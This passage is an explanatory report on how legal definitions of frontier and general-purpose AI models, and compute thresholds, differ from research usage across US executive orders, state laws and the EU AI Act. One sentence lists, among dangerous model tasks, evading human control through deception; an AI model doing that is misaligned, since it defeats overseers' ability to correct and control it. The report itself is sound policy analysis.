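# How legal definitions of frontier AI models and compute thresholds drift from their technical meaning

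## What do researchers mean by training compute, foundation model and frontier model?

Laws in the European Union and several US states place extra duties on developers of the most powerful AI models. To identify these models, a legislature has to choose a term, such as "frontier model", and usually a numerical threshold, most often an amount of computation used in training. The term and threshold stay the same until someone amends them, while the models, the methods for building them and researchers' use of the terms keep changing.

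### Training compute

An AI model of the kind these laws address is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure, called the architecture. Training runs data through the model and gradually adjusts the parameters to improve its outputs. For a language model, the data is text split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) divides training into two stages. In pretraining, the model's only task is to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of general text. The resulting model holds a great deal of information but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training, which Meta defines as any training outside pretraining, then tunes the model to follow instructions, write better code and use tools, and adds safety measures. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit,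 attributed the vast majority of the computation to pretraining.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations it takes to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. It is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP per second would then be the car's speed. In Heim and Koessler's example, Nvidia's A100 processor can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9×10^20 in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or a tenth as many for ten weeks, assuming they always ran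 at their rated speed, which they do not in practice. Many technical papers, including Meta's, write the total as "FLOPs", which a lawyer could easily mistake for a rate, and Heim and Koessler recommend dropping the "s".

Nobody has to count the operations one by one. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out a shortcut for the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. For each token, the computer multiplies once by every parameter and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. This is the forward pass, and it yields a prediction. The backward pass works out how each parameter should change in light of the error and costs about twice as much, so four more operations. With N parameters and D training tokens, the total C is therefore

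C ≈ 6ND

Meta pretrained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens is about 3.8×10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta reports. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold in US state laws.

The shortcut leaves some things out. Kaplan and colleagues dropped the part of the compute that grows with the length of text a model handles at once, because it was small for the models they studied. Their N also excludes the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers the network can process. Other researchers include them, a difference that *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026), which still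 treats 6ND as the standard approximation, counts only these active parameters in N, so a model can take up enormous storage yet need only modest compute to train. Heim and Koessler consider such details not critical, since the compute in the largest runs has been growing about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for describing a trend, but the details would matter a good deal to a developer whose estimate comes out at 9.8×10^25, just under a threshold of 10^26.

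The table below compares five models on one scale. The first three rows come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), the fourth from *ÜberWeb* and the last from Meta.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14×10^23 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.46×10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.63×10^23 |
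| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7×10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8×10^25 |

A model with fewer parameters can take more compute to train if it is trained on more text. Qwen3-8B has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, but training it took more than five times the compute because its developer used 120 times as much text.

### What compute predicts

Regulators would have little use for the total if it predicted nothing about the model. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers of very different sizes, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters, and measured each one's loss, i.e., how badly it predicts the next token in text outside its training data. The loss fell along smooth curves as parameters, data and compute grew, and some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. *From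 Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form as

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

where L is the loss, L∞ a floor that remains however much compute one adds, A a constant and α the return to scale. For language models α tends to be small. Kaplan and colleagues, whose own formula had no floor, put it at about 0.05 for compute spent in the best way. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. If that fit still held at the scale of recent models, which is a large assumption, the whole distance between the European and the American line would be worth an 11% lower loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats scaling laws as local fits to data, with slopes that differ from one training regime to another, and warns against reading them as universal theorems.

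A model's performance also depends on how its developer divides the compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a growing budget should go mostly into larger models, with only slow growth in data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported on more than 400 training runs and concluded instead that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Chinchilla, trained to test this rule, used the same compute budget as the earlier Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and about four times the data. It did better than Gopher across a large range of tasks and beat it by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. The table lists practically the same compute for both models, so any compute threshold would treat them alike.

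Legislators care about what a model can do, and training compute predicts that less reliably than it predicts loss. The UK government's discussion paper reported that average performance over many tasks improves fairly predictably with scale, but that nobody can reliably say in advance which particular abilities the next model will gain. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites arithmetic in the GPT-3 family: the smaller versions scored close to zero, then scores jumped well above chance at around 2×10^22 FLOP. Some researchers regard such jumps as an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, answers that all-or-nothing measures are often the relevant ones, as with how often a self-driving car crashes. On either view, a compute total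 known before training gives lawmakers a rough idea of a model's general ability but a poor idea of any specific danger.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Lawmakers settled on compute, and Heim and Koessler, both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that no other available measure works as well at the moment when a regulator needs it. A developer can estimate the total before training starts from the planned size of the model and its data, and companies already do this because training runs are expensive. Capabilities, by contrast, can't be tested until there is a model. A law based on compute can therefore impose duties early, such as protecting the model against theft during training.

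They add that the measure is hard to game. With a given architecture and training method, a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold gets a weaker model, whereas it may be possible to lower a score on a particular benchmark without losing much real ability. Outsiders can also check the figure, since a cloud provider knows how much computing a customer has used without seeing the customer's data or code.

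Training compute also tracks cost, so a compute threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, not counting staff or earlier experiments, and they call the rental price they used optimistic. Anderljung and colleagues had earlier estimated close to $100 million or more for 10^26. On either estimate, university groups and most start-ups fall well below the American threshold. This protection weakens over time because the computing power a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years.

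Despite these advantages, compute is linked to risk only through a chain of imperfect correlations: compute with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. The last of these depends heavily on things outside the model, such as who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler accept this, call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk, and conclude that a compute threshold should serve only as an initial filter. A model above the threshold should trigger notification, testing and a risk assessment. Apart from a few precautions in the meantime, the results should decide which safeguards the developer must adopt. They compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a full risk assessment only if it does. A biased hiring tool does harm whatever the size of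 its model, and Heim and Koessler think most rules on AI should not depend on compute at all.

Compute can be a crude measure of danger and still work as a first filter, if a better test follows. This argument is weaker for models that the filter misses, because they get no further assessment. The computer scientist Sara Hooker had questioned compute as a proxy for risk and warned that thresholds might soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges what the thresholds are for. They also distinguish deliberate avoidance of a threshold from ordinary improvements in training methods, which they do not count as circumvention. The distinction is fair to developers, but in both cases a capable model falls below the regulator's threshold. Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, and gave the declining importance of pretraining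 as one possible cause. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many developers now also improve performance through inference compute, the operations a finished model uses when it answers. 6ND does not count these operations.

Better proxies exist. Heim and Koessler list risk estimates, capability evaluations and "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for improvements in method. All three are harder to measure than a count of operations, and the first two aren't available early enough for a first screen. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also recommends using a compute threshold as a filter, provided the law includes a way to update the number.

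### Foundation model

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021), a report by more than a hundred researchers at Stanford University, introduced the term "foundation model" for any model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision at scale, that people can adapt to a wide range of other tasks. Self-supervision means training a model on tasks whose answers are already in the data, such as predicting a hidden word in a sentence, so nobody has to label examples by hand.

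The Stanford group wanted to describe a change in how people build AI. By 2021 almost all the best systems for processing language were adaptations of a handful of pretrained models, such as Google's BERT. Any improvement or flaw in one of these models spread to everything built on it. The existing term "pretrained model" described only the technique, and "language model" left out images, speech and much else. The group also rejected "general-purpose model", because it hid the fact that these models are unfinished and need to be adapted before they can do a particular job. The EU's legislators later chose almost exactly that phrase, "general-purpose AI model", for their category.

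The Stanford definition sets no minimum for compute or ability, though "at scale" suggests a lower limit. The smallest GPT-3 model, which took 2.25×10^20 FLOP to train, fits the wording about as well as Llama 3.1 405B, which took roughly 170,000 times as much. This is not a defect for researchers, who wanted a word for a way of working, but it is a problem in a statute, and Anderljung and colleagues doubted that the definition could serve as a legal one. They saw no precise way to say how broad the training data must be, though a large collection of web text is clearly broad and a file of weather records clearly is not. It is also unclear how many tasks make a wide range, though a model that can only generate music presumably has too few. They suggested that a regulator might instead list types of architecture, or behaviours such as competent answers on many subjects, but admitted that this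 did not fully satisfy them either.

### Frontier model

A frontier model is usually a foundation model near the top of its class, but those who use the term disagree about what puts it there. In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI models by their potential danger, as highly capable foundation models that "could" have dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety, e.g., by enabling a non-expert to make a new biological weapon. The word "could" matters because they saw no sign that any model then in use had such capabilities, but wanted rules that would apply before anyone knew whether the next one did. As a first approximation, they proposed looking at models that advance the state of the art. Their definition excludes narrow systems, even very dangerous ones such as a program that searches for toxic molecules, because they thought more targeted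 rules would suit such systems better.

They acknowledged that the definition lacked the precision that regulation needs, and called frontier AI "a dynamic category". Models could drop out of it as society's defences improved, while better algorithms would reduce the compute needed to build a dangerous one. One of several legal tests they mentioned was a threshold of, for example, 10^26 FLOP, the figure that US rules later used. Its main drawback, they noted, was that the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year. They suggested that the threshold might fall by a formula tied to benchmark results, much as many sums of money in US law are adjusted using the consumer price index. They also proposed explicitly exempting models below some such figure, so that small and academic developers would know the rules did not apply to them.

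The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit founded in 2023 and funded by AI companies. For membership purposes, its *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least twelve months, as measured by ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. A new model therefore does not have to be the best in the world, but it stops qualifying once a better rival has been in wide use for a year. The definition does not require the model to be dangerous. The Forum chose a generous test to include companies beyond those at the very top.

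The British government used another definition for the first global summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in 2023. Its introduction for participants, *AI Safety Summit*, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities "present in today's most advanced models". A conference paper can leave open what "today's" refers to. If it means October 2023, the standard stays at the level of GPT-4 and its rivals, and more models meet it each year. If it means the day someone applies the definition, the standard rises as the most advanced models improve.

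Later usage has mostly kept "frontier" relative to the current state of the art. Sexton's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (2026), a policy memo from May 2026, applies the label to the most advanced models at a given time and names seven, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. In November 2026, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) explicitly declined to set a fixed threshold for parameters or training compute. It also extended the term to leading models in specialised fields and to agents and robots built on frontier models. Anderljung and colleagues excluded narrow models in 2023, so the research meaning has shifted in three years. A statute that had copied their definition would now differ from some current usage.

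Llama 3.1 405B shows how a model's status under a relative definition can change while its training compute stays the same. In Meta's own comparison of July 2024, it scored above GPT-4 on most benchmarks, and GPT-4 had by then been on the market for more than a year. It therefore very probably met the Forum's test on the day of its release. By May 2026, Sexton's list included a different Meta model, Muse Spark, instead. Llama 3.1 405B's pretraining compute of 3.8×10^25 operations still puts it above the European threshold and below the American one, as it did when it was among the leading models.

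### Three kinds of drift

Drift here means a growing gap between what a legal term covers and what the technical term describes. It has more than one cause, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

Sometimes the legal term never matched research usage. A law might define a frontier model as any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, whereas researchers use the term for models that are especially capable or dangerous for their time. Later changes can widen or narrow this gap, but updating the threshold will not close it, because researchers do not use the term for a quantity of compute.

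Elsewhere the counting rule is unclear. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and researchers disagree about whether the total should include post-training. Heim and Koessler, who favor counting only pretraining, note that fine-tuning usually adds around 1% but added about 14% in one large case. An extra 14% would bring a model pretrained on 9×10^25 operations above 10^26. Two honest developers with similar models could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether they had exceeded 10^26, depending on whether they counted fine-tuning.

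Finally, a fixed compute threshold can become outdated even when the term is apt and the count is clear. Chinchilla and Gopher showed that a better training method can produce a better model with the same compute. Higher spending also makes training runs larger. The largest probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of that report on the legal blog Inside Privacy. As methods improve, models with worrying capabilities can appear below the threshold, which is a reason to lower it. But as computing gets cheaper, more and smaller developers cross the threshold with models that may by then be well understood, which Heim and Koessler consider a reason to raise it.

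## How did US orders and rules define the models they covered?

The figure of 10^26 operations entered US policy on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on AI (Federal Register, 2023). The order identifies the most powerful models by a description in words and by an amount of computation, which was meant to apply only until the Department of Commerce worked out something better.

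### A description and a number

The order's term is "dual-use foundation model". "Dual-use" is the usual label for technology with both civilian and military applications. To fit the definition, a model must be trained on broad data, generally use self-supervision, contain at least tens of billions of parameters and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it does, on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety.

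The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still meets the definition if safeguards stop users from reaching a dangerous ability.

Much of this wording follows the Stanford definition of a foundation model, with a minimum size added. The requirement that a model have dangerous capabilities is closer to the definition of frontier AI that Anderljung and colleagues had published three months earlier.

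The order then told Commerce to require reports from companies developing "potential" dual-use foundation models. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the file of learned parameters), and the results of red-teaming, which the order defined broadly as structured testing for flaws. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

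Commerce was to set the technical conditions for this duty and update them regularly. Until it did, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For a model trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as the letters of a genome, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Data centres had a separate test, based mainly on a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

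### Where the two tests part

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, calls the first definition subjective and the second a placeholder made of objective criteria. On its reading, only compute determined whether a general-purpose model had to be reported. The first definition still applied to other parts of the order, such as the instruction to write guidelines on testing dual-use foundation models. The guidelines could therefore cover a model that its developer did not have to report.

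Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released while the order was in force, is one example. It was trained on broad data by self-supervision, has far more than tens of billions of parameters, and is used for many kinds of tasks. Whether it was a dual-use foundation model therefore depended on whether it was good at dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to be, and experts might well disagree about that. The numerical test was easy to apply, because training the model took 3.8×10^25 operations, which is below the threshold of 10^26.

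A model can also cross the reporting threshold without meeting the descriptive definition. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion letters of DNA, counting each letter as a token. By the 6ND approximation, this takes about 1.05×10^23 operations, just enough to trigger reporting. The model is too small for the descriptive definition, and its data is hardly broad. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations could also fall outside the definition if testing found no serious dangerous ability and no easy way to add one.

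The biological threshold reached narrow models, which the description could not, and so was the kind of targeted rule that Anderljung and colleagues had preferred for them. The order did not explain the figure, though elsewhere it commissioned a study of biosecurity risks that included models trained on biological data. It also did not put a percentage on "primarily", so it was unclear whether the threshold covered a model trained with 10^25 operations on an even mixture of genomes and scientific papers.

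Companies had to report planned training, but the interim test applied to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, the test covered no model until its training had passed that point. The sensible reading is that a company should report once it planned to exceed the threshold, and Commerce later proposed wording to that effect.

The order also used 10^26 operations as a threshold for reporting by cloud providers. It directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American providers to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. Until Commerce defined that potential, the order treated a model as having it if training required more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster of the size described above, housed in a single data centre. The order therefore used the same amount of compute as a proxy for both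 general danger and usefulness in hacking. Providers would apparently not have had to report a foreign customer who spread the training over several sites.

### What the order counted as an operation

Researchers usually count floating-point operations. The order also counted integer operations, which involve only whole numbers, so a developer could not get below the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. Its definitions did not distinguish between levels of precision, so multiplying two 8-bit numbers counted as much as multiplying two 32-bit numbers, although the 8-bit multiplication takes far less work for the hardware.

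Both definitions of an operation covered any "mathematical operation or assignment", which differed from research usage. In programming, an assignment stores a value under a name, and the 6ND approximation leaves such steps out. If every assignment counted, a model's legal total would be higher than its technical one, by an amount that depended on how engineers had written the software. Probably no one intended this, since companies already had the approximate figure and a literal count would have been very difficult to produce.

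### Why 10^26?

The order gives no reason for setting the threshold at 10^26. Anderljung and colleagues had already used that figure as an example, but the White House may have chosen the same round number independently. Michelle Lopes Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, August 2026) finds no strong technical basis for the threshold and notes that no model on the market had crossed it in 2023.

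The threshold was above every existing model, which is probably the best clue to its purpose. Such a threshold creates no duties for products already on sale and gives the government notice of the next generation. It also fits the precautionary approach of Anderljung and colleagues. This explains why the figure was higher than the largest models of 2023, but not why the White House chose 10^26 over, say, 5×10^25 or 3×10^26. Nothing in the order connects that amount of compute with the ability to help build a weapon.

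xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025 after the order had ended, is thought to have been the first model above the threshold. Maldonado takes this from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of notable models. If Epoch is right, no model released during the order's fifteen months met the general-purpose test. The test may still have had an effect, because companies had to report on models in development, and Grok 3 was very probably in training before the order ended.

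### The Commerce proposal of 2024

Commerce began collecting information with a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The proposal's introduction combined the order's two tests, describing the reporting requirements as meant for dual-use foundation models that also met Commerce's technical conditions. This suggests that a harmless model would be exempt however much compute it had used.

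The proposed regulation itself (2024) had a simpler trigger. It covered "any AI model training run" of more than 10^26 operations, with no mention of danger, breadth or parameters. A company would have to notify the bureau every quarter if it was conducting such a run or planned to start one within six months, and then answer detailed questions within 30 days. This notice requirement settled the problem of timing. The regulation also counted operations per training run rather than per model, which could matter for a model built in several stages.

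The proposal clarified the unit of measurement. Chips commonly multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step, and the bureau specified that this counts as two operations, "consistent with industry conventions". The 6ND approximation also counts it as two. Without this rule, a developer who counted each combined step once could have reported a run of 1.5×10^26 operations as 7.5×10^25 and stayed below the threshold.

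Developers would have had to report a training run that met the trigger whether they kept the model's weights secret or published them for anyone to download, as developers of open-weight models do. The duty covered only American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, and anyone located in the United States. A foreign company training a model abroad would have had nothing to report, even if Americans later used the model.

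Biological models were left out of the quarterly system. The bureau planned to cover them, still at 10^23, in a separate survey.

The order had told Commerce to keep the technical conditions up to date. For computing clusters, the bureau proposed raising the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre. For general-purpose models, it kept the threshold at 10^26. Citing Epoch AI's data, it said this threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use", and it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters.

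The bureau made these remarks to show that the rule would not burden small businesses. They show that convincingly, but they are not evidence that danger begins at 10^26 operations. The bureau expected more companies to cross the threshold as the technology advanced, and said that future updates might limit the increase, evidently by raising the threshold. It did not discuss whether better training methods might produce equally dangerous models with less compute.

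### The AI Diffusion rule

Commerce had not finalized the proposal by 13 January 2025, when it announced a different rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes it as an attempt to balance national security with innovation and the responsible spread of the technology. Most of the rule concerned exports of advanced chips, but it also introduced a control on the weights of certain AI models, again with a threshold of 10^26 training operations.

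The Diffusion rule covered a model only if it was above the compute threshold and its developer had not published its weights. The Federal Register's abstract limits the control to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". An export licence can delay the transfer of a secret file, but it can do little about a file that anyone can already download. Publishing the weights does not make a model less capable, though, and it makes safeguards easier to remove. Executive Order 14110 had counted ease of modification towards calling a model dual-use, whereas the Diffusion rule excluded open-weight models.

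Commerce wanted reports so that it would know what American companies were building, which is useful whatever they later do with the weights. The export control was meant to keep certain weights out of foreign hands. Although both measures used the same compute threshold, they would not have covered the same models.

### How the number outlasted the measures

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and a week after Commerce announced the Diffusion rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies Executive Order 14148 as the order that revoked it. The revocation ended the reporting duty that Executive Order 14110 had created and the instruction to keep the reporting threshold up to date.

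The Diffusion rule lasted a little longer, but its main requirements never came into operation. It took effect on publication, but according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), exporters had 120 days before they needed to comply with most of it. On 13 May 2025, two days before that period ended, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the bureau told its officials not to enforce the requirements, promised a formal notice of rescission and said it would issue a replacement.

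By then, California's legislature had also used 10^26 in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. Revoking the executive order did not change state law or prevent legislatures from reusing the number. Later laws in California, New York and Illinois adopted it, as did the discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act.

In the order, the 10^26 threshold was a temporary condition for reporting, and the order separately described the sort of model the government was worried about. The state laws made the threshold part of the definition of a "frontier model", a term the order did not use for models above it. They also left out the lower threshold for biological models. The order instructed Commerce to revise the figure, whereas California's current law requires only an annual reassessment, as the Center for Data Innovation points out.

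### The federal measures of 2026

The White House later stopped using compute to define the models it covered. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, uses the term "covered frontier model". It directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to receive the label. The order contains no figures for operations, parameters, test scores or anything else.

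This test measures the danger more directly than a count of operations, but it covers fewer kinds of risk. A model that could help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking might have been a dual-use foundation model in 2023, but it would not be a covered frontier model under a purely cyber test. Outsiders also cannot work out which models qualify, because the benchmarks are secret and the agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies, but it cannot find out with a simple calculation before training starts.

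Under the order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order expressly rules out using this provision to create a compulsory licence or approval. In practice, participation may be less voluntary. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. In the *Wall Street Journal* report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Ramkumar (2026) found that some industry executives thought it risky to bypass the review.

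White House officials discussed the detailed plan with technology companies on 4 August. Ramkumar, citing people familiar with the policy, reported that it covers closed American models that show state-of-the-art cybersecurity and hacking abilities on performance benchmarks. His sources expected it to apply to the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but said SpaceX and Meta might fall outside it. They also warned that companies and the White House could interpret "state-of-the-art" differently.

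That phrase brings the federal test closer to how researchers use "frontier", though only in one field. It also means that whether a model is covered can depend on its competitors. Suppose a second-tier company builds a model that is as good at hacking as last year's leading model. The new model is just as dangerous, but it may not be state of the art and so may not need testing. A fixed capability threshold, which the June order seemed to call for, would still cover it.

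Open-weight models are exempt. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributes this to three people familiar with the policy, and Ramkumar reported the same. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that open models did not yet match the most advanced American ones. A test for state-of-the-art ability would exclude weaker models anyway, so the exemption matters only if an open model reaches the top level. It would then remove the review before a release that nobody can take back. The White House may have accepted this risk to avoid slowing American developers. Dahlkamp and colleagues describe the wider policy as an attempt to limit security risks without losing the technology race to China.

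All these details of the August plan come from unnamed sources, and no official text was available to check them against. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the administration finalised the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that there was still no public answer as to which models the framework covers.

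## What does the EU AI Act count as a general-purpose model, and when is the risk "systemic"?

Unlike the White House, the European Union has published its test for covered models. The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, places duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models" and adds heavier ones for models that carry "systemic risk". The provider is usually the company that develops a model and offers it in the EU under its own name, wherever that company is based. The Act defines both categories in words, and each now also has a compute threshold. The Act itself sets the threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 operations, while later guidelines set the one for general-purpose models at 10^23.

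### From "foundation model" to "general-purpose AI model"

When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. That scheme doesn't suit a model with thousands of possible uses. The Parliament and the Council of member states' governments added a chapter on general-purpose models to the proposal, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025).

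In its negotiating position of June 2023, the European Parliament called general-purpose models "foundation models". It defined them as models trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks, which is close to the Stanford definition of 2021.

Article 3(63) of the final text instead defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of a variety of downstream systems, i.e., products that people build on top of it. The phrase "broad data" no longer appears, and self-supervised training on a large amount of data remains only as an example, so a model trained in some other way could also qualify.

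The Parliament's wording described how developers make a model and how others can adapt it, whereas the final wording depends on what the model can already do. Suppose a company trains a vision model on billions of web photographs, and other firms adapt it to read medical scans, count crops and spot faulty parts. This is a foundation model in the Stanford sense, but it is much harder to call it a general-purpose AI model, because it may not perform any of these tasks competently before those firms adapt it.

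The final definition also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Stanford definition has no such exception, since researchers have no reason to classify a model by whether it is on the market.

In everyday use, "general-purpose AI" and "foundation model" are still used interchangeably. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), a news report on the Commission's guidelines, treats "general-purpose AI (GPAI) or foundation models" as a single group. This does little harm when the subject is a chatbot from Google or OpenAI, which is clearly both.

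### What each tier requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. It must also keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build on the model. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes the weights and certain other details, is exempt from the documentation and information duties but must still have the copyright policy and publish the training summary.

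The open-source exemption does not apply if the model carries systemic risk. The provider must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, and evaluate it, including by adversarial testing.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 and include fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Developers therefore have good reason to know which tier their models are in.

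### The 10^23 threshold

Article 3(63) does not give developers a test they can easily apply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) are meant to provide one. The Commission thought it impossible to list the abilities a general-purpose model must have, so it chose an "indicative criterion" instead. A model meets it if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

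The figure of 10^23 FLOP derives from a recital, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act. Under that recital, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general. The Commission considers 10^23 FLOP typical for a model of that size trained on a lot of data. By the 6ND approximation, a billion parameters and 10^23 FLOP imply nearly 17 trillion tokens, more text than Meta used for a model with 405 billion parameters. At Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, training a billion-parameter model would take only 1.2×10^20 FLOP, more than 800 times less. The two figures fit the same model only because developers now train small models on far more text than they once did. The Commission acknowledges this by calling the figure typical "as of the time of writing".

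The April 2025 draft had set the threshold at 10^22 operations, a tenth of the final 10^23. The Commission explains that several of the draft's reference models fell below 10^23, but that academic groups and non-profits had trained these purely for research, so they did not represent the models the Act should cover. The increase matters for mid-sized models from the GPT-3 period. Training a model with 13 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3 used, takes about 2.3×10^22 operations, which is above the draft threshold but below the final one. The full GPT-3 took only about three times the final threshold.

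The guidelines allow exceptions to the criterion in both directions. A model below 10^23 operations still counts as general-purpose if, exceptionally, it is general and competent enough, and a model above the threshold does not count if it can competently do only a narrow set of things. The table below lists the Commission's own examples of the second case. The Commission assumes 10^24 operations for each model, ten times the threshold, and would exclude all of them if their abilities are as narrow as described.

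| What the model was trained to do | Does it meet the indicative criterion? |
|---|---|
| Transcribe speech | Yes, it generates text |
| Turn text into speech | Yes, it generates speech |
| Increase the resolution of images | Yes, according to the Commission |
| Fill in damaged or missing parts of images | Yes, according to the Commission |
| Compose music with lyrics from text prompts | Yes, it generates sung words |
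| Produce sound effects, with some poor-quality speech | Yes, it generates speech |
| Play chess or video games | No |
| Model the weather or physical systems | No |

The two image-editing examples do not quite fit the Commission's own rule, which covers models that make images from text, because a program that sharpens a photograph starts from an image. Such programs are too narrow to count as general-purpose models either way, but the developer of a broader image editor could reasonably wonder whether the rule covers their model.

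The table also shows that classification can depend on what counts as performing a task "competently". The sound-effects model can produce speech, but the Commission describes that speech as too inconsistent to sustain a brief conversation, and so does not count it as a further ability. The guidelines set no standard for competence and no minimum number of tasks. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw this difficulty with the phrase "a wide range" in 2023. The compute threshold settles easy cases quickly, but hard cases still require a judgment about how many tasks a model can perform and how well.

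### Article 51 and "high-impact capabilities"

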